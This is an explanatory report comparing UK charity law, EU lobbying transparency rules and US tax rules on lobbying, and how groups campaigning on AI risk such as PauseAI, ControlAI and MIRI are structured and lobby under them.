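The Charity Commission would refuse to register the Superintelligence Ban Campaign, even if the group only published leaflets, because its purpose is political. The Commission's guidance, CC9, gives the example of an organization that aims to protect life by preventing all abortions, which is a political purpose because it "can only be achieved through a change in law". A group set up to oppose a new airport runway would also be refused, because it opposes government policy. The American rule on action organizations is similar, but a group there can at least argue that it studies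 its aim rather than advocating it.

The founders could start again with a broader aim, such as protecting the public from dangerous AI. In another of CC9's examples, an environmental group wants to change the government's policy on airports, and the Commission would register it if this was only part of a wider range of work. The AI group could research safety methods, teach the public, and press companies and their shareholders to halt risky projects. If it still did almost nothing except lobby for the ban, the Commission would probably refuse to register it despite the new wording.

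Otherwise it can become a company limited by guarantee and spend all its money on seeking the ban, for as long as it likes.

In return, the company gives up Gift Aid, the main tax relief on donations to British charities. When a taxpayer gives a charity £100, the charity can claim another £25 from the government. If the donor pays income tax at 40 percent, she can also claim back £25, so the charity receives £125 and she pays £75. If she gave the £75 to the company instead, it would receive £75, and each pound would have to do 67 percent more good there to match her gift to the charity. The company also lacks charities' exemption from tax on investment income, which the anti-vivisectionists were fighting for in 1947.

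Charitable foundations are also harder to approach for funding. A charity that gives money to a campaign must ensure that all the money goes toward the charity's own purposes. A foundation might pay the company for research into AI safety, but a general grant toward a political purpose would be improper.

Some charities work alongside a separate campaigning company, much as American charities use 501(c)(4) affiliates. For example, a charity called AI Risk Explained could teach the public while a separate company, the Superintelligence Ban Campaign, lobbied for a ban, provided that the charity did not subsidize the company.

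### ControlAI and PauseAI UK

Two of the best-known British groups that campaign on extreme risks from AI are companies limited by guarantee. ControlAI's *About Us* describes its British organization as a nonprofit of this kind but does not explain the choice. ControlAI drafts legislation and tries to influence policymakers. Charities can do both, so these activities alone do not show that ControlAI was ineligible to register as one.

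PauseAI UK Ltd dates from December 2023, according to CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, a profile based on company data. The group has said that it has no registered charity because it engages in political activity. This explanation is incomplete, because charities may engage in political activity too. The group's purpose is a bigger obstacle. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives its primary policy goal as a global pause on AI development under an international agency, which only governments could create.

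PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. If it were a charity and all its donors were British taxpayers, they would need to give £80,000, and Gift Aid would supply the other £20,000.

The Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, which coordinates most of the national groups, has charitable tax status. Donors can deduct their gifts to it in the Netherlands, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Its stated goal is to mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI, which is much broader than seeking a pause. PauseAI Global initially paid all of PauseAI UK's costs and expected to be able to do so until mid-2026. Donations that were tax-deductible in the Netherlands may therefore have funded part of PauseAI UK's campaign, which could not offer Gift Aid.

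### Election law and lobbying registers

Election law applies to both charities and companies. In the 12 months before a general election, an organization must notify the Electoral Commission if it intends to spend more than £10,000 across the UK on regulated campaigning. It must also record its spending and donations if it spends more than £20,000 in England or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, according to Civil Society's *Government publishes guidance on non-party campaigning*.

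Spending counts only if people could reasonably regard it as intended to influence how the public votes. The law firm Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non-party campaigners* quotes the Electoral Commission's view that charities that follow charity law will rarely meet this test. A company is more likely to meet it. If the Superintelligence Ban Campaign spent £15,000 across England on leaflets naming the candidates who supported a ban, it would probably have to notify the Electoral Commission. Private meetings with MPs about a bill would not normally count.

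These rules may soon become stricter. The Representation of the People Bill, which reached the House of Lords in September 2026, would require campaigners as well as parties to check where their donations come from, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *New Representation of the People Bill*.

The UK's register of lobbyists covers far less than the American one. According to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, only businesses and individuals registered for value-added tax have to join, and only if they contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a paying client. Charities have no general exemption, so one that lobbied ministers for paying clients might have to register. But an organization does not have to register if its own employees and volunteers meet ordinary MPs, and the public may never learn of these meetings.

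Scotland has a stricter lobbying register. It covers employees, including those of charities, who speak face to face with members of the Scottish Parliament on behalf of their own organization. Unpaid volunteers and most organizations with fewer than ten full-time staff are exempt.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own charity regulators. Northern Ireland's follows much the same distinction between purposes and activities as England's. The Scottish statute expressly excludes bodies that exist to advance a political party, but does not expressly exclude those that exist to change the law. This would be of limited help to a Scottish group that wanted to ban superintelligence, because the group would still have to fit one of the statute's charitable purposes, and the tax authorities use the English definition of a charity throughout the UK to decide who can claim Gift Aid.

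### Do the rules discourage campaigning?

Critics object both to the rule itself and to its effect on cautious trustees. Kós (2020), then president of New Zealand's Court of Appeal, argued against the rule in *Murky Waters, Muddled Thinking*. He pointed out that nineteenth-century law accepted anti-slavery campaigners as charitable, and he called it remarkable that a court should refuse to rule on whether abolishing torture benefits the public. He also thought the rule favors the status quo. Although CC9 treats seeking and opposing a change in the law as equally political, a charity that teaches people about the benefits of AI needs no new law to succeed, while a group that fears AI often does.

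Australia and New Zealand have dropped the rule. In 2010 Australia's highest court accepted Aid/Watch, a group that campaigned for more effective foreign aid, as a charity because public debate about how to relieve poverty is itself a benefit, so the judges did not have to decide whether Aid/Watch was right. New Zealand's Supreme Court abandoned the rule in a 2014 case about Greenpeace, but it expected that campaigning for a cause would often still fail to qualify as charitable. Judges there consider the end, means and manner of the campaign, a test that Kós found too vague.

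The Australian approach seems better. It removes the need for judges to predict a law's effects, which was the main justification for the English rule. It would also treat groups for and against a ban on superintelligence equally. The drawback is that taxpayers would subsidize many more campaigns, including some that most of them dislike. Parliament should decide whether Britain accepts that drawback, and the Charity Commission could not change the rule on its own.

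In practice, the rules can deter trustees from campaigning that the law allows. The Charity Commission acknowledged this in its CC9 guidance, writing that some charities had been too cautious and inclined to "self-censor" their campaigning, so it set out their freedoms before the restrictions. The lawyers Steeden and Collings (2023) wrote a guide for campaigners partly to dispel myths about charity law and the election rules. They advised charities to learn the rules, and said that charities that do so very often find the rules would not stop them.

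In February 2026, ahead of the Welsh and local elections, the Charity Commission responded to a newer concern that opponents use complaints to silence charities. In *Charities and campaigning* (2026), it promised to stand by charities' right to campaign. It said it would assess every complaint but would not be drawn into those that "seek to weaponise the legitimate work of charities".

This should reassure the trustees of AI Risk Explained if an AI company complains about their day at Westminster. It is less useful to a charity that has spent three years and most of its budget on an AI bill, because the Commission has never said when a temporary campaign becomes permanent. A few worked examples with dates and budgets would help such a charity more than another promise of support.

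## The EU Transparency Register and volunteer lobbying

The European Union does not limit how much a nonprofit may lobby. Its Transparency Register is a public database of organizations and people who try to influence EU policy. Groups that join it disclose their aims, staff and funding. Limits on lobbying come from the country where a group has its tax or charity status. If AI Risk Explained, the English education charity, asked the EU for a new law, that would be political activity under English charity law whether or not the charity had joined the register.

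The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, runs the register jointly with the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which pass them. The register had close to 12,500 entries in February 2024, and more than a quarter were nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), according to the European Parliament (2024).

### Who counts as a lobbyist

The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) sets out the rules agreed by the three institutions. It covers any activity meant to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making, which can include meetings, events, position papers, open letters, commissioned research and "communication campaigns, platforms, networks and grassroots initiatives". This is much broader than the definition of lobbying under the American 501(h) rules. A campaign to persuade the public that the EU should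 regulate AI more strictly is covered even if it never tells anyone to contact a politician.

Under the agreement, an AI researcher who answers an official's specific request for data or expertise is not lobbying, and neither is someone who happens to meet a politician on a train. The agreement also exempts political parties, churches and the governments of EU countries, though it does cover some bodies that represent churches or have links to parties.

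The most important exemption for volunteers is for people who act "in a strictly personal capacity and not in association with others". The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* interpret this narrowly. The register's rules still apply to people who join together to promote a cause, for instance through a grassroots movement, even if their group is small, has no legal form and has no office in the EU.

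The agreement behind the register binds only the EU institutions, although officials call the register mandatory. An organization that lobbies without registering breaks no law and pays no fine, but each institution closes certain meetings and events to unregistered lobbyists.

### A delegation to the European Parliament

Europeans for Tested AI, a hypothetical nonprofit in Brussels, has three employees and a budget of €400,000. It wants to bring 40 volunteers from 12 countries to meet members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and ask for an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The amendment would require outside safety tests of the most powerful models.

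Whether the group must register depends on whom it wants to meet and what else it plans to do in the building. The table is based on *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by three officials from the register's secretariat, and on the register's guidelines.

| What the group wants to do | Must it be registered? |
|---|---|
| Meet an MEP | No, but Parliament recommends that MEPs meet only registered lobbyists |
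| Obtain long-term passes to Parliament | Yes |
| Speak at or help organize a public event on Parliament's premises | Yes |
| Take part in an intergroup, an informal group of MEPs interested in one subject | Yes |
| Have a scheduled meeting with a manager in Parliament's administration | Yes |
| Meet a European commissioner, a member of the commissioner's private office or a Commission manager | Yes |
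| Meet a Commission official who is not a manager | No, but the Commission strongly recommends that staff check the register first |

The group could therefore hold its lobby day without registering, as long as the volunteers met only MEPs. The volunteers would normally enter the building as guests of the MEPs' offices. Some MEPs might refuse to see an unregistered group. Those who agreed would have to publish any scheduled meeting about parliamentary business, so there would still be a public record of the group's lobbying.

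If the group also wanted to hold a panel discussion inside Parliament, or its director wanted to follow up with a head of unit at the Commission, it would need to register first. Registration involves no test of merit, and the form takes 20 to 30 minutes. But the secretariat has to approve the application, so the group should apply well before the volunteers book their trains.

The volunteers do not register individually. Under the agreement, what people do exclusively on behalf of an association counts as the association's activity. An organization with chapters in several countries should register them all under a single entry.

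A citizen who acts only for herself is not a lobbyist under the agreement. For example, a teacher from Seville who arranges on her own to see her MEP in Brussels about the testing amendment has nothing to declare. If she comes with Europeans for Tested AI and asks for the amendment on its behalf, her visit is part of the group's lobbying. If she and nine friends organize their own trip, they are an informal group and the agreement covers them, but they can still meet MEPs without registering.

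It is harder to classify a supporter who gets the idea of lobbying from the group's newsletter and then acts alone. She probably still acts in a personal capacity if she chooses her own message and does not claim to represent anyone. The guidelines do not specify how much help a citizen can receive from a campaign before she counts as part of it.

### PauseAI's conference in Parliament

PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament on February 23, 2026, and then a demonstration outside, in the Place du Luxembourg. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the speakers included computer scientist Stuart Russell, PauseAI chief executive Maxime Fournes, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Several MEPs also took part, and about 100 people joined the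 demonstration.

The registration rule for events in Parliament applies to interest groups that help organize an event as well as to its speakers, so PauseAI would have needed to be registered. Its account of the day does not mention registration, but that is not evidence that it was unregistered. PauseAI did not need to register to hold the demonstration, although the register covers campaigns of this kind.

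The conference also illustrates why a group might want volunteers in Brussels as well as experts. Da Rui and Fournes report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. A visit from constituents is one way to show that support.

### What the group declares

On its registration form, Europeans for Tested AI would describe its goals and name the AI Act as a law it wants to influence. It would also state how many people lobby for it and how much of their time this takes. These figures include volunteers, unlike those in the quarterly reports that American groups file with Congress.

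The form overstates the work of occasional volunteers because the smallest of its five options is 10 percent of a full-time job. If the group entered each of its 40 volunteers at 10 percent, the register would show the equivalent of four full-time lobbyists. If each volunteer gave two days a year, their actual work would total 80 days, or a little over a third of one full-time job. The group should explain the difference in the form's text box, because a journalist comparing the totals might otherwise conclude that it had a larger lobbying staff than many companies.

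As a body that does not represent commercial interests, the group must also declare its total budget and its main types of funding. It must name any donor who gives more than both €10,000 and 10 percent of the budget. With a budget of €400,000, it would have to name a foundation that gave €50,000 but not one that gave €35,000. The percentage threshold makes the rule weaker for large organizations, because a group with a budget of €20 million could accept €2 million from one donor without naming the donor.

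The group would not have to declare what the delegation cost, so anyone who wanted the figure would have to ask for it. Companies and trade associations must estimate their annual spending on EU lobbying, but noncommercial groups have not had to since September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). LobbyFacts is a database run by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organizations that monitor lobbying.

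### Conduct, complaints and removal

Registered groups must follow a code of conduct. Their representatives must give their own name, the group's name and its registration number when they deal with EU institutions. They may not seek information or decisions through dishonesty, undue pressure or offensive language, and the information they put in the register must be complete and accurate. Europeans for Tested AI should therefore print its registration number on the handout and teach volunteers to give their own name and the group's name when they introduce themselves.

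Anyone, including an AI company that opposes the testing amendment, can complain to the secretariat that a registered group has broken the code. The complaint must be in writing, come within a year of the alleged breach, and include the complainant's name and supporting evidence. Unlike the IRS, the secretariat must investigate any admissible complaint. The group has 20 working days to respond.

Suppose the company shows that the group failed to name a €50,000 donor. If the group corrects its entry within those 20 working days, the secretariat closes the case. If the group refuses, the secretariat can remove it from the register. For a serious breach, the secretariat can also publish the decision and bar the group from registering again for up to two years. The group could ask the register's management board to review these measures, and then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union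 or the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

A small group is more likely to lose its place by forgetting its required annual update. If it misses the deadline, the register's software suspends its entry, then removes it if the group does not update it within two weeks.

### Two AI safety groups in the registers

The Future Society, an American 501(c)(3) charity based in Boston, joined the EU register in 2018. Its entry of September 23, 2024, preserved by LobbyFacts, gives an unusually detailed view of an AI safety group's work in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute is also registered. Its website about the AI Act gives the institute's registration number and lists two European priorities: promoting the beneficial development of AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons.

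The institute also appears in Germany's lobbying register, which covers lobbying of the federal government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. It first registered there in January 2022. The table compares The Future Society's EU entry with the institute's German entry, *Future of Life Institute* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

| | The Future Society, EU register, September 23, 2024 | Future of Life Institute, German register, June 30, 2026 |
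|---|---|---|
| People who lobby | 4 | 3 |
| Full-time equivalent | 2 | 0 |
| Spending on lobbying | Not required | €0 in 2025 |
| Overall finances | Budget of €1,990,992 in 2023 | About €38.5 million in donations in 2025 |
| Largest named donor | DALHAP Investments, €750,000 | Lightcone Foundation, about €38.5 million |
| Main aim | To align AI through better governance | To strengthen the state's capacity to deal with advanced AI, and promote international agreements on military AI |

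The Future Society named five donors, who together gave €1,921,000, or about 96 percent of its budget. It did not have to name one of them, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, because that foundation's €155,000 was less than 10 percent of the budget. The Future of Life Institute gave €365,000, so the register also shows how AI safety groups fund one another. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave €377,000, but it manages donor-advised funds, so the money may have come from a donor who will never be publicly named.

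The named gifts account for all except about €70,000 of the budget, but according to the entry, sponsors of an annual event supply 10 to 12.5 percent of yearly revenue, which would be roughly €200,000 or more. The discrepancy may have a simple explanation, such as income that exceeded the budget, but the entry does not include enough detail to confirm it.

LobbyFacts also lists seven meetings between The Future Society and senior Commission staff. Five were about the AI Act. The other two have the same date, subject and official, so they are probably one meeting listed twice, an error that LobbyFacts warns about. The Future Society had no passes to Parliament at the time. For a policy group that wants to discuss the details of a law, regular access to a commissioner's office may be more useful than a parliamentary pass.

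The institute's German entry shows that registering in Brussels does not cover lobbying in national capitals. In 2025 it declared in Germany that it wanted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to require review by qualified, independent third parties (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025). The code is an EU matter, but national governments help make EU policy, so lobbyists also approach them at home.

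Unlike the EU form, the German form includes a figure for lobbying costs even for an NGO. The institute reported zero costs and zero staff time for 2025. Its entry describes the institute's contacts with German politicians as occasional, so the amounts may have been too small to count. These figures do not show what the institute spends in Brussels or Washington.

### Money from the EU and from foreign governments

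A dispute over EU grants to campaigning nonprofits intensified in 2025. Center-right MEPs objected that the Commission had funded environmental groups whose work plans included lobbying MEPs for particular policies. The Commission conceded that some of these plans had included inappropriate lobbying. The groups replied that the grants were lawful and helped them compete with industry.

Both sides had a point. The Commission should not pay outsiders to promote its positions to the legislators who are meant to check it. But industry has far more money. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) reports that 173 companies and trade associations declared a total of €381.75 million in annual EU lobbying spending. The EU could keep supporting nonprofits but refuse to pay them to lobby specific MEPs, much as American foundations may support a charity but not earmark a grant for its lobby day.

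Registered groups must declare EU grants toward their operating costs. The dispute matters little to AI safety groups that are funded by private donations. All of The Future Society's named donors in 2023 were private, and the Future of Life Institute reported no public grants above €10,000 in its German entry for 2025.

In December 2023, the Commission also proposed a directive on lobbying on behalf of governments outside the EU. The proposal would require organizations that provide such lobbying as a service to join a national register, and they could be fined if they did not. Many nonprofits feared that this would mark them as foreign agents, a label that governments elsewhere have used against their critics. The Commission answered that the directive would require disclosure and would not ban any activity.

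Under that text, a private American foundation would not count as a foreign government merely because it is American. The Future Society could accept its money and lobby in Brussels without falling under the directive, unless a government were acting through the foundation.

### How much the register misses

The European Court of Auditors reviewed the register in 2024 and found that EU institutions required registration only for certain activities and for contact with their most senior staff, and had few means of enforcing the rules. Lobbyists could also avoid leaving a record by approaching officials without an appointment. The funding of more than one in three NGOs was unclear, according to *EU auditors say lobbyists can easily slip under bloc's radar*.

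Registrants in the EU Transparency Register choose which kind of interest they represent. According to Table.Media's *Court of Auditors* (2024), an NGO that claims to promote only its own interests, or those of its members, fills in the part of the form meant for companies and does not have to name its donors. An AI group funded by a single investor could use this to avoid naming that investor, though the register's secretariat might question its choice.

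The secretariat's willingness to ask such questions has been in doubt. The European Court of Auditors' *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots* reports that the European Ombudsman found maladministration because the secretariat had failed to carry out meaningful investigations. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green MEP, still complains that there are no effective sanctions and that the quality of the data depends on what lobbyists choose to disclose.

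The institutions have answered some of this criticism. Navarro and colleagues report that the secretariat checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries in 2024. By November 2025, it had made more than 6,000 checks of new applications that year, but only about 1,800 of existing entries. Officials are therefore looking at the data, but these figures don't include how many errors they found.

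The institutions have also barred more of their officials from meeting unregistered lobbyists. The Commission now applies this rule to all its managers. Since September 1, 2025, a decision of the European Parliament (2025) has applied it to scheduled meetings with Parliament's own managers, down to team leaders. Citizens visiting Parliament do not count as lobbyists under the decision.

They have been less willing to reopen the agreement itself, which they had to review by July 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025), the register's management board concluded that it worked well, and national delegations in a Council working group agreed that no revision was necessary and that further improvements were possible within the existing rules. Parliament had called for a fully mandatory register after the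 2022 "Qatargate" scandal, in which investigators accused MEPs of taking bribes to serve Qatar's interests.

Parliament could close the largest remaining gap by requiring its members to hold scheduled meetings only with registered groups. Registering would take Europeans for Tested AI half an hour, plus an annual update, and the teacher from Seville could still see her MEP without filling in a form. Reinstating the requirement that noncommercial groups estimate their lobbying costs would be just as useful. Voters can see roughly what an AI company spends in Brussels, and they have the same interest in knowing what its critics spend.

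## Which AI safety groups hold lobby days, and under what legal form

PauseAI US brought volunteers from across the country to Washington in April 2026 to meet their legislators' staff. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, so lobby days are not limited to 501(c)(4) organizations.

The table compares PauseAI US with five other groups that try to influence American AI policy, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI smarter than humans. Where an entry is "unknown", the answer could be yes or no.

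| Group | Legal form | Annual spending | Reported lobbying | Brings volunteers to legislators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | 501(c)(3) charity | $249,095 (2024) | $21,752 on its lobbying program (2024) | Yes (April 2026) |
| MIRI | 501(c)(3) charity with the 501(h) election | $6.5 million (2024) | $232,701 (2023), $56,933 (2024) | Unknown |
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) charity | $17.4 million (2024) | About $450,000 through an outside firm (total through March 2026) | Unknown |
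| ControlAI's US organization | 501(c)(4) | Unknown | Over 100 briefings since mid-2025, cost unknown | Unknown, but it helps constituents send messages |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | Unknown | $2.1 million (period unknown) | Unknown |
| Encode | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently $50,000 (April–June 2025) | Unknown |

The lobbying figures measure different things, so they are a poor way to rank the groups. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives the total that an electing charity must report to the IRS. The PauseAI US figure, from Siviq, is the cost of a program that the group calls lobbying. Congress.wiki counts what the Future of Life Institute paid the law firm Dentons and leaves out spending on the institute's own staff. Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI risk, gives the $2.1 million figure for Americans for Responsible Innovation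 but does not specify the years.

Encode began as a youth campaign for AI regulation. A quarterly report in the U.S. Senate (2025) lobbying database lists $50,000 for lobbying. The report is very probably Encode's, because Sunny Gandhi, who has led Encode's political work, submitted it.

### How PauseAI US became a charity

PauseAI US started in 2024 as a project sponsored by Manifund, which let its American donors deduct their gifts.

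The arrangement also helped a donor abroad, Greg Colbourn, who gave one bitcoin, worth $90,000. In a comment on the PauseAI US fundraising page, he estimated that going through Manifund let him give about 32 percent more because he avoided British capital gains tax.

In its November 2024 appeal, PauseAI US (2024) reported that it had received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, and could pay its costs only until the end of the year. The Manifund appeal raised $100,000, more than a third of what the group needed for 2025.

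Once PauseAI US had its own 501(c)(3) status, it could take tax-deductible gifts directly, so it closed its Manifund page to save the 5 percent fee. Its lobbying also no longer counted toward a sponsor's lobbying limit.

The group's organizing director, Felix De Simone, had already been lobbying in Washington since August 2024. By November he had spoken to 16 congressional offices and planned to speak to more than 50 others over the next six months. He had previously met with about 60 legislative offices in Massachusetts and California while working on environmental campaigns.

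PauseAI US spent $21,752 on its lobbying program in 2024, about 9 percent of its expenses. That figure excludes management costs, some of which a charity must count if it has made the 501(h) election. Including a proportional share of those costs would bring the total to about $31,300, still well below the ceiling of about $49,800 that would apply if the group had made the election.

It is unknown whether the group has made the election, but its heavy reliance on volunteers gives it more reason to than most. One drawback is that much of the cost of its lobbying program's workshops, which teach the public to contact their representatives, would probably count toward the smaller grassroots ceiling.

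The group's status is also relevant to the rule about aims that require legislation. PauseAI US told the IRS that its purpose is to use education to encourage Americans to help bring about a global pause. Its main request is an international treaty, but it has written that most of its good effects will probably come from changing what people consider reasonable, even if no treaty follows. This is close to the best defense such a group has, since education can change opinion without a new law. The IRS could still revisit the question in an audit, particularly if lobbying came to dominate the group's work.

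### Why PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI Global

In 2024 a donor asked why he had to choose between PauseAI US and PauseAI Global instead of giving to one organization that could spend the money where it was most needed. Holly Elmore, founder and executive director of PauseAI US, answered that the two are separate legal entities "particularly because PauseAI US does lobbying" and has to follow American lobbying law closely.

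American law makes it convenient, though not mandatory, to keep the American group separate from the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global. American donors generally cannot deduct gifts to a foreign charity such as the foundation. An independent American board also makes it easier to show that nobody abroad directs the group's lobbying, which matters under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

Joep Meindertsma, who chairs the Dutch foundation according to PauseAI, was also the secretary of PauseAI US in 2024. He was one of five unpaid directors, so he could not control the American group alone.

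Elmore gave practical reasons too. PauseAI Global had no full-time employees at the time and wanted to pay volunteers stipends, which she said was easy in the Netherlands. She preferred to hire employees who would organize volunteers for protests and lobbying. She was asking the donor to choose her organization, so she was not neutral, but her point about lobbying is sound because most of it takes place within one country, under that country's rules.

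### The lobby days of April 2026

For the conference in Washington, De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 people, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account by a MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity. De Simone could not get appointments with every office, so some volunteers dropped in, left material and asked for a contact.

The writer met staff of three New Jersey legislators and then joined De Simone at the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas. Escobar had planned to attend, but a vote delayed her and she only came in to say hello. One aide asked when the writer expected dangerous AI to arrive, and another asked how PauseAI US dealt with the AI companies. The writer thought the meetings had made progress but found this hard to judge because aides are polite to everyone.

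The organizers told volunteers to first ask legislators to support a global treaty to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a compromise, volunteers could ask legislators to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The writer reports that PauseAI US considered the bill good enough to endorse "with their limited lobbying budget".

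That order of requests suits an electing charity well. Under the 501(h) rules, asking for a treaty before negotiations begin is probably not lobbying, and a public statement about extinction is not legislation. Only the request to support the bill clearly counts as lobbying. If volunteers mentioned the bill in half of their meetings, the charity could argue that the other half did not count toward its lobbying limit. PauseAI US may have chosen the order for purely political reasons, though, since the treaty is its main goal.

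Connor Leahy, who leads ControlAI's work in the United States, advised volunteers at the training to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty needs the Senate's approval. The writer thought "treaty" was fine for a constituent to use. Leahy meant this as political advice, but the distinction also matters for tax, because the 501(h) rule on treaties does not cover agreements that the president can conclude alone.

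PauseAI US had about 30 local groups at the time and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. It has since reported more than 50 groups in 25 states. These groups also arrange meetings with legislators in their home districts. PauseAI US counts 194 meetings with lawmakers in total, and more than 5,000 calls and emails.

### ControlAI's US organization

ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. It states on its website that it works in the United States through a 501(c)(4) organization.

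According to ControlAI, the American organization has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. That figure doesn't separate legislators from their aides, so it is unclear how many legislators heard the argument in person. ControlAI also reports helping citizens send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support a ban on superintelligence. It invites supporters to join local chapters, but it is unknown whether these chapters take people to meet legislators.

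The 501(c)(4) form suits ControlAI's work for two reasons. Probably only governments can achieve a ban, so ControlAI would have trouble qualifying as a charity. It also depends heavily on appeals to the public, which the 501(h) rules limit most tightly. If each message cost only 10 cents in software, advertising and staff time, 195,000 of them would cost $19,500, more than a charity that had made the 501(h) election and had PauseAI US's budget could spend on grassroots lobbying in a year.

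ControlAI may have chosen the form for either reason, or because it wanted to lobby without tracking how much it did. It is selective about what it lobbies for. For example, it does not support a moratorium on AI data centers, because it thinks such policies fail to address the risk of extinction.

PauseAI US, the charity, reports nearly twice as many meetings as ControlAI reports briefings, but ControlAI reports 39 times as many messages as PauseAI US reports calls and emails. The limit on charities' grassroots lobbying could explain part of the gap in messages, calls and emails, but so could a larger budget or easier software. The counts also cover different periods, and a phone call takes more effort than sending a prepared message. One group may count a five-minute visit as a meeting while the other counts only longer briefings.

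ControlAI also employs registered lobbyists, and another registrant took it on as a client in March 2026. It therefore seems to combine professional lobbying with public pressure.

### Groups that could lobby more than they do

MIRI has made the 501(h) election, and its lobbying limit for 2024 was $475,435. It spent $56,933 on lobbying that year, about 12 percent of the limit. In 2023 it spent $232,701, against a limit of $427,858.

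MIRI's lobbying spending fell by three-quarters while its ceiling rose, so the ceiling cannot explain the fall. MIRI had not run out of money either. It spent almost $5 million more than it took in during 2024 but ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets. It could have spent about $418,000 more on lobbying without exceeding the ceiling, enough for four lobby days like the $88,000 one planned by Citizens for Tested AI.

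MIRI reported no grassroots lobbying in 2024, although it could have spent up to $118,859 on it. Its researchers instead wrote about how governments could verify an international agreement on AI, and its communications staff gave interviews and explained the risks to newcomers and policymakers.

The Future of Life Institute is larger still. ProPublica, which republishes tax filings, gives its 2024 expenses as $17.4 million. If it had made the election and nearly all of that counted as exempt purpose expenditures, its lobbying limit would have been close to the $1 million maximum. It could have paid Dentons the whole $450,000 in one year and still had about half the limit left for lobbying by its own staff. It employs a director of US policy, who earned $186,436 in 2024, so it probably spent more on lobbying than it paid Dentons.

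Americans for Responsible Innovation has no limit on how much it can lobby. Its best-known work makes sensible use of political connections, relying on people who already hold office, and does not need volunteers. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman. The group helped organize a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, almost evenly split between Republicans and Democrats, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

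The law may matter more to the size of Americans for Responsible Innovation's budget. If the group spent its $2.1 million in one year, it spent more than twice what an electing charity may spend on lobbying annually. If it spread the money over three years, a very large charity could legally have spent as much.

Other 501(c)(4) groups have lobbied in different ways. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid outside lobbyists, while the Center for AI Policy brought student teams to Capitol Hill and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers.

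### What holds other charities back

Manny, writing about charities in general, says that charity leaders and the public commonly believe charities may not lobby at all. She argues that this confusion holds charities back more than any real legal limit does.

The tiny share of charities that make the 501(h) election fits her argument but does not prove it, because many of the others may never have wanted to lobby. A food bank that never contacts a legislator, for example, has no reason to file Form 5768, the election form.

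In 1987, a House subcommittee similarly found that unclear rules, combined with the threat of losing tax exemption, might stop careful charities from doing what the law allowed, while other organizations got around the law too easily. IRS lawyers who worked on the lobbying regulations described the subcommittee's view as being that the rules "fail to deter abusers, but do deter nonabusers". These were informed judgments, but nobody had counted how many charities were deterred.

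Independent Sector, a national association of nonprofits and foundations, reported in *The Retreat of Influence* (2023) that a much smaller share of charities lobbied than in a survey from 2000. Congress did not tighten the lobbying limits in between, so a stricter law cannot explain the decline. Inflation reduced the real value of the fixed dollar ceilings, but those apply only to the few charities that have made the 501(h) election. Differences between the surveys could account for some of the change.

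Charities that make the election very likely lobby more than others, because a charity that plans to lobby has the most reason to file the form. They would lobby more even if the election had never persuaded anyone to lobby. A better test would offer training on the election to half of a randomly chosen group of charities and compare how much each half lobbied over the next few years.

### Does the form shape the lobbying?

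The AI safety groups also chose their own legal forms, so it is hard to tell whether the form affects how much a group lobbies. A group that plans to spend millions on lobbying has good reason to become a 501(c)(4) organization. The 501(c)(4)s would therefore lobby more even if the form had no effect on their plans.

The six groups differ in too many other ways to show whether legal form affects which of them hold lobby days. The Future of Life Institute spends about 70 times as much as PauseAI US, and the groups' goals range from a worldwide ban to domestic regulation. PauseAI US is the only one confirmed to hold lobby days, so a few new facts about the other five could change the pattern completely. Its lobby days prove that a charity can hold them, but one case is not enough to tell how likely charities are to do so.

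The rules might encourage electing charities to use volunteers, because unpaid time does not count toward their lobbying ceilings. A 501(c)(4) organization doesn't have this incentive and can hire professionals if it has the money. If so, lobby days should be more common among charities, but MIRI reported little lobbying of any kind despite a large unused allowance.

PauseAI US lobbied while Manifund sponsored it and continued after becoming an independent charity, so its new status did not cause it to start lobbying. This history is more informative than a comparison with other groups because it covers the same group before and after a legal change. The new status may have helped PauseAI US grow, since it no longer paid Manifund's fee, but the group also gained staff experience and new volunteers over the same period.

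### Caution, money and strategy

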